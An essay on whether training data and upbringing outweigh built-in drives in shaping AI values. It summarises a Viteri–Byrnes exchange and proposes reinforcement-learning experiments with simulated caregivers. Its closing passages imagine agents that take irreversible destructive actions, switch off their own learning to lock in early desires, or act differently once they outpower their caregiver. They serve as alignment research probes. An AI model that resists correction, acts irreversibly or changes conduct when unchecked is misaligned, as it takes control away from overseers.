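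### Could nurture outweigh nature for machines?

Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023) that an AI system's training data and training procedure matter more than its chips, network design or learning algorithm. His main reason is that there may be only a few ways for a mind to work well. Image-recognition networks that are accurate enough tend to develop the same internal features, such as detectors for curves. Viteri thinks values may converge too, since they are made of concepts.

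He imagines octopuses that invent modern AI. They would have needed chip factories, worldwide supply chains and large-scale cooperation to get that far, and he expects they would have reasonably human values by then. This doesn't reassure him about AI, because a fast machine could become dangerous long before any such pressure made it wise. He concludes that the job of people working on AI safety is, more or less, to be good parents.

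Byrnes replied that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. When Viteri objected that he was talking about an AI, Byrnes gave the example of a program that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays itself for ten years. The program is an AI and lives in the same house as the children, but it doesn't have a human childhood. Children play together because of a desire that comes from inside them.

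Byrnes made a similar point about systems that learn by predicting what comes next, such as language models. Such a system would say "I'm hungry" where other people usually say it. If it had its own hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal doesn't help predict what others do. Viteri answered that programmers would have to shape how the system interacts with its surroundings, but only lightly. He suggested a kind of kindergarten in which language models talk to one another, and those that communicate honestly find more partners to learn from. Byrnes objected that these models would already have learned from huge amounts of human writing, which no child does.

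Much of this disagreement is about words. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, including the rule that scores the system, while Byrnes counts that rule as nature. They could agree about every experiment and still disagree about the essay's title. The remaining factual question is whether pressure to be competent pushes very different learners toward the same values, and a nursery with one infant and one caregiver is far too small to answer it.

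### Releasing the grown agents

Experimenters could use simulated caregivers to test whether continued learning erases the effects of upbringing. They would raise copies of one infant design with different caregivers, release them all into the same new world with their learning switched on, and measure how fast they become alike. Frankenhuis and colleagues (2019) recommend using reinforcement learning to study the related question of when natural selection favours fixed traits, a switch set by early experience, or gradual learning throughout development.

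Agents with the same caregiver will also differ by chance, so the experimenter needs to know how large that difference is. Call it the floor. If the effect of upbringing has a half-life h, then at time t after release

gap(t) = floor + (gap at release − floor) × ½^(t/h)

Suppose the gap between agents raised by different caregivers is 40 points at release and decays toward a floor of 8. It would be 24 after one half-life, 16 after two and 12 after three. If the gap stops falling at 24, the caregivers have had a lasting effect. The experimenter would have to run the test for several half-lives to tell a lasting effect from one that fades slowly.

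The agents should live both together in the new world and alone in separate copies of it. Agents that share a world could grow alike by adapting to each other, which would show little about whether each would have outgrown its caregiver alone. It would also help to release a group raised without a caregiver. If all the agents end up behaving like that group, the reward function and the world have determined the outcome.

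The effects of some upbringings will probably fade faster than those of others. Suppose that in Zhou and colleagues' row of cells, an infant raised by the punishing caregiver meets one that always comforts, and the simulator no longer returns the infant to cell 0 at intervals. The infant avoids cell 0, so it discovers the change only by accident. If 5% of its actions are random and a third of those are steps left, it moves from cell 1 into cell 0 about once in 60 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, halving the error in a single estimate takes about seven visits, or some 400 steps spent in cell 1. An infant raised by the comforting caregiver that then meets the punishing one goes straight to the caregiver whenever it is upset, so it needs only about seven bouts of distress to learn as much. Distrust learned from a punishing caregiver would therefore last longer than trust learned from a comforting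 one, and it might last forever in an agent that never acts at random.

The same experiment could test some of the reasons for doubt. The experimenter could add an action that changes the world permanently, such as destroying a shared food supply, and see whether agents from different nurseries take it before their differences have faded. Another action could let an agent switch off its own learning. If agents with harsh caregivers used it as soon as it was available, that would be a small-scale example of childhood desires getting locked in.

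To test the claim that good care is enough, the experimenter would also vary the reward function. Some infants would get a reward for another agent's welfare and others would not, and the same gentle caregiver would raise both kinds. After release, each infant should have a chance to help a stranger at some loss to itself. If only those with the built-in reward help, that supports the lever argument, at least for that kind of learner.

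These experiments can't show whether ordinary parenting shapes human adults, which is a question for studies of families, or whether anyone can work out how human social drives operate, which is a question for neuroscientists. They can show how an agent behaves once it is much more capable than everyone around it only if the experimenter gives it that power inside the simulation, which would be worth doing. If an agent shared its food while its caregiver was stronger, the experimenter could make the agent the stronger one and see whether it still shares with the same caregiver.
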